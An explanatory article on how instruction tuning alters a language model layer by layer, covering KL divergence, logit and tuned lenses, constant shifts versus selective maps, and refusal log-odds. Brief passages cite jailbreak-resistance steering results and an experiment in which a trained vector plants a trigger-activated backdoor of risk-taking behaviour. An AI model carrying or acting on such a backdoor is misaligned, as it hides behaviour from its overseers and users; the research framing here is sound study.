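# Does instruction tuning change a language model uniformly at its final layer?

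## The claim and the terms it uses

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a language model, a network built to predict the next piece of a text, into an assistant that follows requests. For many openly released models, researchers have both the base model, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned model, which began as a copy of the base model and was then trained further. If both versions receive a prompt asking how to get into a neighbour's email account and another asking for a lemon cake recipe, the base model continues each prompt as it would a passage on a web page, perhaps with an answer or another question of the same sort. The tuned model declines the email request and writes out the recipe. Each version is a stack of several dozen layers, and a researcher can record the numbers that every layer produces. Comparing these numbers can show where in the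 stack the two versions start to differ, and whether they differ at the same place and in the same way for the refusal as for the recipe.

When researchers compare a language model before and after instruction tuning, layer by layer, the measured difference is often largest at the last layer. One possible interpretation is that tuning applies the same change to every input at that layer, and that the differences between behaviours (refusing, flattering the user, keeping to a format) arise only afterwards. This interpretation combines several claims, and separating them requires defining some terms.

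### The two versions of a model

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes the stages that usually follow. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It is then trained on preferences, for instance through direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for outputs that match what people prefer.

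Instruction tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so layer 12 of the tuned model still corresponds to layer 12 of the base model. Nearly every comparison between the two models relies on this correspondence, which lets researchers subtract one model's numbers from the other's without first matching them up.

The word "base" covers models with different kinds of pretraining. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) contrasts Google's Gemma-2, whose developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, whose developers mixed it in. A comparison that uses a Qwen-2.5 base model therefore starts from a network already exposed to much of what instruction tuning teaches.

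The same prompt can also give the two models different inputs. A tuned model normally receives the user's words inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models have no such template. In their work on refusal in *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) handled this by recording the tuned model at the last marker of the template and the base model at a plain line break after the instruction. This pairing is sensible, but the two tokens are different, which may account for part of any gap measured between the models.

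### From the prompt to the next token

The model first looks up a vector for each token of the prompt, a list of up to several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer then reads the stream and adds something to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

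$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other positions, and $m_\ell$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Through attention, a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The first token of an answer therefore depends on the state at the last position of the prompt, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens.

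After the last layer, number $L$, three steps remain. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the usual recipe: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, then multiply by learned weights and add a learned offset. Some models, Llama 2 among them, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. Next, the unembedding, a large matrix $W_U$, turns the normalised vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 entries or more. These scores are the logits:

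$$z = W_U \,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$$

Last, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only two tokens, "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") and "Sure", equal logits would give each a probability of 50%. Logits of 2.2 for "I" and 0 for "Sure" would give 90% and 10%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again on the longer text.

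### KL divergence

To say how far a tuned model has moved from its base model, researchers need a distance between two such sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Suppose that after the email request the tuned model gives "I" 90% and "Sure" 10%, while the base model gives them 50% each. With $P$ as the tuned model and $Q$ as the base model,

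$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same divergence is 0.531 bits. The order of the two distributions also matters. With the base model as $P$ and the tuned model as $Q$, the result is 0.511 nats, so a figure for KL divergence is incomplete without the order. If tuning had instead pushed the model towards "Sure", to 10% and 90%, the first calculation would still give 0.368 nats, because KL divergence measures how much the distributions differ but doesn't show which token became more likely.

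The formula needs probabilities, and the residual stream in the middle of a network holds none. A common way round this is the logit lens: take the stream after an intermediate layer and apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The result is a next-token distribution for every layer, and hence a KL divergence for every layer. But researchers use the same arithmetic for quite different comparisons:

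- One model, two prompts. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compares prompts that an algorithm has optimised with prompts in natural language.
- Two models, one prompt. *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (2025) compares models that handle both images and text with the versions of them that came out of reinforcement learning.
- One model, one prompt, two depths. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, measures how far each layer's decoded distribution lies from the model's own final one.

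Only comparing two models on the same prompt directly measures what tuning changed at a given layer. Comparing two depths of one model shows when its prediction settles. That distance cannot peak at the final layer, where it is zero because the final distribution is being compared with itself. A graph of "KL by layer" can show any of these comparisons, and readers who confuse them will draw the wrong conclusion about where tuning acts.

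### Three statements in one

Let $\Delta_\ell(x)$ stand for the difference that tuning makes at layer $\ell$ for a prompt $x$, that is, the tuned model's residual stream minus the base model's. The reading under examination then comes apart into three statements:

1. Location: the difference between the two models is largest at the final layer.
2. Sameness: at the final layer, the difference is the same for all behaviours.
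3. Timing: tuning begins to treat one behaviour differently from another only after the final layer.

The claim about location concerns depth, and a researcher can test it with one set of prompts by averaging the difference over all of them and plotting the average against the layer number. The result depends a lot on the measure used. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses several, including the angle between the two models' vectors and the distance between their average vectors, and these need not peak at the same layer as KL divergence. The residual stream also accumulates, so the difference at layer 32 contains whatever the previous 31 layers have contributed and can be the largest of all even if tuning left the weights of layer 32 unchanged. Finding the largest difference at the final layer therefore doesn't show that the final layer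 produced it. The final layer here means the last block alone, whereas many studies report on late layers, roughly the last 40% of the stack.

A uniform change is one that is the same across prompts. Testing for it requires measurements at the same layer on at least two kinds of prompt, because a single average can't show whether the change differs between them. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) uses this kind of design, comparing base and tuned Gemma-2-9B separately on ordinary web text and on prompts written to test instruction following. "The same" can mean the same vector, the same map from old state to new, or only the same size, and these have very different implications for behaviour.

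Timing is about the order of events within the computation. It concerns behavioural selectivity, a difference between differences: whether $\Delta_\ell$ for the email request differs from $\Delta_\ell$ for the cake request. A difference between the residual streams themselves doesn't bear on timing, because the two requests contain different words and so their streams differ at every layer in both models, tuned or not. If the two values of $\Delta_\ell$ differ at layer 10 in a way that contributes to the refusal, timing is false, whatever happens at the final layer. If timing is true, few operations remain that could separate the two requests. Within a single step, only the final normalisation, the unembedding, the softmax and the choice of a token come after the last layer, though the chosen token is then fed back as input and affects everything the model computes next.

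This table uses invented numbers for a 32-layer model to show how the statements differ. Each number is the size of the difference between the base and tuned models, in arbitrary units, and "sameness" here refers only to size.

| Case | Layer 16, email / cake | Layer 32, email / cake | Location | Sameness | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 1 | 10 / 10 | true | true | possible |
| B | 1 / 1 | 10 / 4 | true | false | false |
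| C | 4 / 1 | 10 / 10 | true | true | false |
| D | 6 / 6 | 3 / 3 | false | true | possible |

In case C, someone who looked only at layer 32 would find a large and equal difference for both prompts and might conclude that tuning treats them alike, even though the model had already handled them differently at layer 16. Cases A and D are marked "possible" rather than "true" because differences of equal size can still point in different directions. Case B rests on the assumption that the gap between 10 and 4 is related to refusing. If the gap came only from the length of the prompts, for example, sameness would still be false, but timing could be true.

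### Rival accounts

Other descriptions of what tuning does are in circulation. They overlap in places, and a model could fit more than one of them.

- A shallow change in output style: the model acquires its knowledge in the first training, and tuning mainly teaches it the format and manner of a reply, a view that Chunting Zhou and colleagues formulated in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis.
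- A reweighting of existing features: the base model already has the features it needs (directions in its activations that stand for recognisable concepts, such as Python code), and tuning alters when and how strongly each becomes active, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift.
- A new link between representation and output: the base model already represents a property, such as whether a statement is true or whether an explanation uses an analogy, and tuning changes how that representation drives the answer, an idea that both Laubrock and Xu develop.
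- Coordinated changes across depth: tuning alters early and late layers together, so that a late change may work properly only on the state that the tuned earlier layers prepare for it, a possibility that Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, set out to test by feeding the late layers of one version with the earlier state of the other.

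## What a uniform change at the final layer would do to behaviour

The meaning of "uniform" determines whether a uniform change at the final layer could make a model refuse the email request and still write out the cake recipe. It could mean that tuning adds the same vector to every input's activation, applies the same map to every activation, or moves every activation by the same distance.

### The same vector, the same map or the same size

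The strictest version is a constant shift. Tuning adds one fixed vector $v$ to the final residual stream, whatever the prompt:

$$h_L^{\text{tuned}}(x) = h_L^{\text{base}}(x) + v$$

Researchers also change models' behaviour without retraining by adding fixed vectors, called steering vectors, as the models run. Some fine-tuning does nearly the same thing. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the riskier of two options, by training a small add-on to a single early or middle layer. They recorded the vector the add-on contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. On three of the four kinds of task, almost all the vectors lay along the same line.

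A shared affine map is looser. It multiplies every vector by the same matrix $A$ and adds the same offset $b$:

$$h_L^{\text{tuned}}(x) = A\,h_L^{\text{base}}(x) + b$$

The matrix can change some requests and leave others alone, because it can stretch some directions without stretching the rest. Suppose a vector had only two entries, one for the topic and one for how harmful the request is, so that the cake recipe is (3, 0) and the email request is (3, 1). Multiplying the second entry by 5 leaves the recipe at (3, 0) but changes the email request to (3, 5). *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which concerns image generators, describes about the simplest weight update that can act selectively in this way. It adds one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the input.

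Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) designed selective linear maps in *AlphaSteer*, with a separate matrix for each layer they steered. They made the matrices respond only to directions that the activations of benign prompts hardly use, then fitted them to push malicious prompts towards refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the matrices together raised the rate at which the model resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals) from 48% to 92%, while compliance with safe questions fell only slightly, from 92.4% to 91.2%. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped all the jailbreaks, but compliance with safe questions fell to 4%. The experiment shows that linear maps can be selective, but because it steered selected layers of an already tuned model, it does not show what a single map would achieve at the final layer or what instruction tuning does. The maps may also have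 drawbacks that these figures do not capture. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a better trade-off for its own method, which sets the steering strength token by token, with the widest gap on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The claim that tuning applies the same map to every input is nearly empty unless it limits the kind of map. A layer is a single function that the model applies to every prompt, both before and after tuning, and this would hold even if tuning changed only refusals. Finding a single map from the base model's vectors to the tuned model's would be no more informative. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under mild assumptions a transformer almost never gives two different prompts the same vector at the last position, and they found no such case in billions of comparisons across six language models.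 One could therefore always write a lookup table that takes each base vector to its tuned counterpart, and this table would count as one function for all inputs.

Even an affine map can fit arbitrary changes if there are few enough prompts. If each vector has 4,096 entries, some affine map will reproduce any changes on up to 4,097 prompts, as long as the base vectors are affinely independent. A good fit is therefore evidence of an affine change only on prompts that were not used to fit the map.

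A change of the same size for every request restricts behaviour least. If tuning moves the representations of both requests by ten units, it may move the email request towards "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and the recipe request towards "Sure". It may also move both a long way without affecting the output. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which the whole residual stream rotates, the weights that read it rotate to match, and the later computation stays exactly the same, ignoring normalisation.

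Of the three versions, only the constant shift rules out treating different prompts differently at the final layer, so the hypothesis is substantive only in that version.

### What comes after the final layer

If tuning makes the same shift for all prompts up to and including the final layer, then any difference in its effect on their answers has to arise later. Within one step, little remains to be done:

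$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L(x))\big)$$

Normalisation, unembedding and softmax work only on the vector at the last position. They can't go back to the words of the prompt to check whether the request is harmful. So if tuning changes the next-token probabilities more for the email request than for the recipe, one or more of the following must hold:

- The change in the final vector already differed between the two requests.
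- The fixed steps turned equal changes in the vector into unequal changes in probability.
- Tuning altered the unembedding, or the learned weights of the final normalisation.

Adding the same vector $v$ to every final-layer vector can affect outputs unequally, because normalisation removes differences in length. Miyashita (2026) explains in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* that only the direction of the final vector then decides which tokens score highest. A fixed $v$ turns a short vector further than a long one. For example, if $v$ has length 10 and is at right angles to the base vector, adding it turns a base vector of length 100 by about 6 degrees and one of length 20 by about 27 degrees.

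Some units in the last layer affect the output almost entirely through normalisation. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), they write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they hardly favour any token directly, but they add length to the vector and normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) switched off the three strongest such units in GPT-2 Medium, which mainly changed how spread out the probabilities were and had little effect on which tokens the model predicted. Normalisation is therefore a plausible source of differences in confidence, but a less likely source of refusals that appear for one request and not for another.

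A changed unembedding could also affect prompts selectively, as an affine map can. If tuning adds a matrix $\Delta W$ to $W_U$, the logits change by $\Delta W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L(x))$, which depends on the prompt. But the new unembedding can separate only prompts that the final vector already separates. Miyashita found that tuning restructured $W_U$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B but left it virtually unchanged in Gemma-2-2B.

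### How a constant shift can produce selective refusals

The softmax can make one constant shift look like a targeted change in behaviour. The easiest way to see this is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of one half has log-odds of 0, and adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20. If we ignore normalisation for now, a constant shift $v$ adds the same vector, $W_U v$, to the logits for every prompt. If its entry is 3 for the token that opens a refusal and 0 for every other token, the log-odds of that token rise by exactly 3 on every prompt.

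Suppose the base model's log-odds of a refusal opening are −2 for the email request and −8 for the cake recipe. If tuning adds 3 to both, they rise to 1 and −5. The probability of a refusal opening then rises from 0.12 to 0.73 for the email request, but only from 0.0003 to 0.007 for the recipe. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that tuning had taught the model to refuse harmful requests, although it changed the log-odds equally for both. The probability rises much more for the email request because its log-odds were already six units higher in the base model, close enough to zero for the same shift to have a large effect on probability.

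In this example, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, with the tuned model as $P$, is 1.01 nats for the email request and 0.014 nats for the recipe. A constant shift can therefore produce a much larger output divergence on harmful prompts.

But a constant shift can be selective only if the base model separates the prompts widely enough and the shift is neither too small nor too large. If tuning had added 12 instead of 3, the refusal opening would have a probability above 0.999 for the email request and 0.98 for the recipe, and the tuned model would refuse nearly everything. Much the same happened when Sheng and colleagues added their refusal vector to every prompt.

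Base models separate harmful from harmless requests to some extent. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that they refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. The rise from 48% to 90% is about 2.3 in log-odds. If all requests in a group had the same log-odds of refusal, a uniform shift of that size would have raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to about 23%, but they stayed at 3%. This counts somewhat against a uniform shift, but group averages can't rule one out. If the base model almost always refuses three in a hundred harmless requests and almost never refuses the others, the same shift would leave the average close to 3%.

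Assistant-style data in the pretraining text may also partly explain the separation in the base model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports substantial refusal rates in Qwen's pretrained models and attributes them to examples in that text. A small uniform shift might be enough for such a model, whereas another base model might need to learn the distinction during tuning.

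In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a constant shift at the last layer, though for mathematics rather than refusals. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained a single vector at the output of its final layer, with a reward for correct answers. This vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one. The model added the vector at every position, but the probabilities changed mostly at the first token of the answer, where "To" became much more likely. According to the paper, this happens because the vector's effect passes through the softmax and so depends on the existing logits. "To" is a natural first word for a solution but presumably very unlikely at most later positions, where a boost of the same size makes little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only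 a modest part of the gap.

A constant vector can do more when layers remain above it. Sinii and colleagues got a larger gain from a vector one layer lower in the Qwen model, largely because the last block's feed-forward network processed it. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector on a backdoor task, in which the model should take risks only if the prompt contains a trigger. Although they added the vector to every prompt, the model took risks only when the trigger was present. They tentatively suggest that the vector changed which earlier tokens the later attention layers drew on. When they restored the base model's attention queries (the vectors that determine where attention goes) in the layers above, the backdoor stopped working. No attention layer follows the final layer, so a vector added there can't be selective in this way.

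### How one changed token becomes a different answer

A shift at the final layer directly changes only the next-token probabilities, because no later layer uses the result. It affects the rest of the answer only through the token that the software picks. Once that token is "I", every layer processes the prompt followed by the start of a refusal. If the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, the shift either changes which token is picked or has no effect on the text. In the worked example, the answer to every email request now opens with a refusal, and no answer to a cake request does.

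Once an answer begins with a refusal, a base model can often continue it without instruction tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced base models to begin with refusal phrases of this sort, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B. The ordinary text used to train base models contains many refusals, and the models continue them in the usual way.

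Forcing the same refusal opening on every prompt stops a model from refusing selectively. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model forced to start every answer with "I can't" refused all the harmful tasks in one test set, but also far too many harmless tasks in others. A constant shift to the logits would produce selective refusals only if the base model's own logits already favoured the refusal opening more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

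The first token had a similar effect in the mathematics experiment. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using their vector, the base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

After the first generated token, the base and tuned models may be processing different text, which alone makes their activations differ at every layer. To isolate what tuning changed, a comparison has to use the last position of the prompt or run both models on the same answer.

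### How to tell a constant shift from a selective change

A model can answer selectively even if the shift is constant, so testing for a constant shift requires measuring the final vectors and the logits. The predictions differ as follows, though those about log-odds are only approximate because of normalisation.

| Measurement | Constant shift | Selective change |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors $\Delta_L(x)$ | Same direction and length for every prompt | Direction or length varies with the behaviour |
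| Log-odds of a refusal opening | Rise by the same amount everywhere | Rise more for some kinds of prompt |
| A harmful and a harmless prompt with equal refusal log-odds in the base model | Still equal after tuning | Come apart |
| Order of prompts by refusal log-odds | Stays the same | Some prompts change places |
| Average shift on neutral prompts, added to the base model | Reproduces the tuned behaviour | Reproduces only part of it |

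Pairs of prompts with the same refusal log-odds in the base model give an especially clear test. Suppose the base model's log-odds of opening with a refusal are −2 for both the email request and a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A constant shift of 3 would raise the probability of a refusal opening to 0.73 for both. If the tuned model refuses the email request but answers the question, the change was selective.

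Comparing only the vectors' directions is a weaker test of uniformity. Wang and colleagues ignored length and sign, so vectors along one line could still be long for some prompts and short for others, which would make tuning selective.

A more general method is to rank maps by how much freedom they have, and to ask how far up the ranking one has to go before a map predicts the change on new prompts. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, use five classes, each of which includes the ones before it. In slightly simplified notation they are:

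- Translation, $h + b$, which moves all vectors by the same amount.
- Rotation with uniform scaling, $cQh + b$, which also turns or reflects the whole cloud of vectors and enlarges or shrinks it.
- Rotation with axis scaling, $DQh + b$, which stretches each axis by its own factor.
- Affine, $Ah + b$, which can mix the dimensions freely.
- Nonlinear, for which they use a small neural network.

They score each class by the share of the change that it explains on inputs held back from the fitting:

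$$R^2_k = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}_0 - \mathrm{RSS}_k}{\mathrm{RSS}_0}$$

$\mathrm{RSS}_0$ is the total squared distance between the two sets of vectors, and $\mathrm{RSS}_k$ is the same quantity after applying the best map of class $k$. Each map is also tested causally, by putting the mapped vector into the running model and checking the output.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied this analysis to changes of prompt within one model, not to tuning. One such change was from asking about a story's topic to asking about its emotion. Translation, a constant shift, explained the largest share of the change, but it preserves the distances between stories, so it can't bring the sad stories closer together. Affine maps were the first to come close to reproducing the arrangement of stories under the emotion question, and nonlinear maps came somewhat closer. Behaviour also improved with each class of map beyond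 translation. Similarly, a constant shift could explain most of the difference between a base and a tuned model while the refusals depended on the rest.

Other maps sometimes fit better than a translation (a constant shift). *Steering Awareness* (2025) fitted maps from vectors injected into a model to the changes they caused at a later layer. On concepts held out from the fitting, the cosine similarity between predicted and true changes, where 1 means the same direction, was only 0.31 for a constant shift, compared with 0.44 for pure scaling and 0.85 for an affine map.

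For instruction tuning, the most direct version of the test is to fit a translation on neutral prompts, such as web text and plain factual questions, and then try it on prompts that call for refusal, flattery or a set format. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* found that Gemma-2-9B's base and tuned activations stayed similar at all depths on web text but diverged in the later layers on instructions. A translation fitted on web text alone could therefore fail merely because it missed how tuning changes activations on instructions in general. Fitting on harmless instructions as well guards against this. Testing the translation on a second neutral set, such as computer code, shows how much accuracy it loses on any unfamiliar kind of text. A loss on the behavioural prompts is evidence of selectivity only if it is larger than the loss on that second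 set.

If an affine map fails the same test, the result is harder to interpret. Fitting on neutral prompts doesn't determine the map's effect in directions that only harmful prompts occupy, so a single affine map might still describe both groups. To find out, a researcher has to include some of the harmful prompts in the fitting and test the map on the rest.

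## What KL divergence between activations can show about groups of prompts

Fitting maps from one model's states to the other's requires the activation vectors. Many researchers instead report a single KL divergence for each layer, because it is easier to average over a group of prompts and to plot. KL divergence compares probability distributions, so they first have to turn the activations into distributions, and every way of doing so leaves out part of what tuning may have changed.

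### Four ways to turn activations into distributions

The logit lens decodes the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one. Researchers can then compare the two models' decoded distributions for the same prompt:

$$q_\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell(x))\big)$$

$$D_\ell(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x)\,\|\,q_\ell^{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

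At the final layer, this measure is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. At every layer, it misses information that the unembedding doesn't turn into scores. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B's activations identify the noun that carries out a second verb (in "Anna promised Ben to leave", Anna is the one who leaves). A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations, found the right noun in 93.8% of cases in the base model and 83.3% in the tuned one. Reading the activations through the unembedding gave only 70.8% and 66.7%. Accuracy therefore fell by 10.5 percentage points with the probe but only about 4 with the unembedding, so comparing the models through the unembedding alone would have understated the change.

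A researcher must also choose which model's unembedding matrix to use. If tuning changed that matrix, as Miyashita found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, decoding each model with its own matrix mixes changes in the activations with changes in the matrix. Decoding both with the base model's matrix isolates the changes in the activations, but the final-layer result is then no longer the divergence between the models' actual outputs.

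Comparing only part of the vocabulary can also hide changes. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares LLaMA-3-8B with fine-tuned versions of it at the first predicted token. It keeps only the ten tokens the fine-tuned model scores highest and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. This stops thousands of irrelevant tokens from distorting the result, but it also drops any token the base model favoured and tuning suppressed. Suppose the base model gives each of those ten tokens a third of its tuned probability and puts the rest on "Sure", which is not among the ten. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical and the KL divergence is 0, whereas over the full vocabulary it would be about 1.1 nats.

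Another option is to apply a softmax directly to the coordinates of the activation vector:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_k e^{h_k}}$$

*Penrose Tiled Low-Rank Compression and Section-Wise Q&A Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests using this divergence to train a compressed model to keep the original's internal activations. It works as a training target because it reaches zero only when the two vectors match up to a constant added to every coordinate. But it is hard to interpret as a measure of change, because the coordinates aren't competing outcomes as tokens are, and a single large one can take nearly all the probability. If one coordinate is 50 in both models and the other 4,095 lie between −3 and 3, those 4,095 could change completely within that range and the KL divergence would stay close to zero.

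The remaining two options describe a whole group of prompts at once. One is to fit a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to the activations that each model produces for the group. With averages $\mu_t$ and $\mu_b$ for the tuned and base models, covariance matrices $\Sigma_t$ and $\Sigma_b$ (which record how the coordinates vary, singly and together) and $d$ coordinates, the divergence is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_b^{-1}\Sigma_t) + (\mu_t-\mu_b)^\top \Sigma_b^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_b) - d + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_b}{\det \Sigma_t}\Big]$$

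For vectors of 4,096 entries, each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and an estimate from fewer than 4,097 prompts has no inverse. Researchers then have to restrict the calculation to a few directions or assume that the coordinates vary independently. A fitted Gaussian also captures only averages and spreads. A neuron whose activation is −2 for half the prompts and 2 for the other half has the same fitted Gaussian as a neuron whose activations form a single peak with the same average and spread.

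Histograms avoid this by counting, for each neuron separately, how many prompts fall into each range of values. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) plots such distributions for neurons in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, including a neuron in layer 2 whose distribution has two peaks. But separate histograms ignore how neurons vary together. For example, two neurons might always have the same sign in the base model and opposite signs in the tuned one, while each is positive half the time in both models. Each neuron's histogram can then be identical in the two models, making every divergence zero, even though the models never produce the same combination of signs.

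Gaussians and histograms also don't record which prompt produced which vector. If tuning swapped the vectors of the email request and the cake recipe and changed nothing else, the group's distribution would be unchanged and the divergence would be zero.

### The logit lens in early layers

The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers, because training fits the unembedding only to the output of the final layer. An early residual stream holds information in directions that later layers use and change, and the unembedding may map those directions to more or less arbitrary tokens. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to every layer of 50 models and measured the divergence between neighbouring layers. The median was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation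 of 13. By comparison, the median divergence between the final outputs of 66 fine-tuned models and those of their base models was 0.40 bits per byte. They warn that logits decoded from shallow layers contain a lot of noise.

This noise can make the difference between base and tuned models look larger or smaller than it is. If the lens produces nearly the same meaningless distribution for both models at layer 5, the KL divergence there will be small even when the vectors differ considerably. A rise in KL divergence towards the last layer may therefore be partly due to the lens becoming more accurate with depth.

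The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer before decoding:

$$q_\ell^{\text{lens}}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell\,h_\ell(x) + b_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers choose the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ to make the decoded distribution as close as possible, on average, to the model's final distribution. This corrects for any consistent rotation, stretching or displacement between layer $\ell$ and the last layer. The decoded distribution then estimates the model's final prediction, as far as an affine map can recover it from layer $\ell$.

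The choice of lens can change the numbers considerably. Zhou's *The Convergence Gap* measured how far the late layers of six base models and their instruction-tuned versions were from each model's own final prediction. The instruction-tuned models were further away with both lenses, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and by 0.762 nats, almost 80% more, with the tuned lens.

When researchers use the tuned lens to compare two models at the same layer, training a separate lens for each model can also hide the change they want to find. If instruction tuning adds a fixed vector at layer 10 and later layers remove it, the tuned model's lens will learn to subtract that vector, and the two decoded distributions will match. Using the base model's lens for both models keeps the shift visible, but that lens was not trained on the tuned model's activations and may decode them badly.

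### From a peak at the final layer to a uniform change

A team could use any of these measures to argue for a uniform change. It would give both models a set of harmful requests, a set of questions that invite flattery and a set of prompts that call for a particular format, then average the KL divergence at every layer for each set. If all three curves peaked at the last layer and the peaks did not differ significantly, the team would conclude that tuning makes a single change at the final layer that is the same for every behaviour, and that refusing, flattering and formatting diverge only afterwards.

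Blackwell's blog post *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* uses similar reasoning but doesn't compare groups of prompts. Blackwell compared several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. At 70 billion parameters, an adapter trained on the Alpaca instruction data changed the model's internals least but its output most. The output's KL divergence from the base model was 1.41, and the two models agreed on the most likely token only 41% of the time. Because the activations shifted mainly in the final 30% of the layers, Blackwell concluded that the adapter was reweighting existing circuitry to steer the output towards the format of an instruction-following answer.

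That conclusion is about depth and does not establish whether the change was the same for every kind of prompt. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of Blackwell's tools, could help answer this. It measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, after subtracting the average vector from each model's activations, so adding one fixed vector to every activation does not change the score. If CKA fell in the final layers, tuning must have done more there than apply a constant shift.

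### Equal divergence from different changes

KL divergence measures the size of a change and gives no direction, so equal values can come from unrelated changes. The Gaussian formula shows this most simply when both covariance matrices are the identity, meaning that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and none are correlated. The divergence then reduces to half the squared distance between the averages:

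$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_t - \mu_b \rVert^2$$

Suppose tuning shifts the activations for harmful requests by (2, 0) and those for flattery prompts by (0, 2). The KL divergence is 2 nats for both groups. If the first coordinate determines how strongly the model leans towards refusing, tuning strengthens that tendency for the harmful requests but not for the flattery prompts. Two groups can therefore have identical KL curves even if tuning affected refusal in only one of them.

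*Dissecting Language Models* gives a related reason not to score neurons by KL divergence. Two distributions with the same average but different spreads can have a large divergence, which does not show which spread is larger. In a comparison of base and tuned models, a high value could mean that tuning strengthened a neuron's response to some prompts or weakened its response to all of them.

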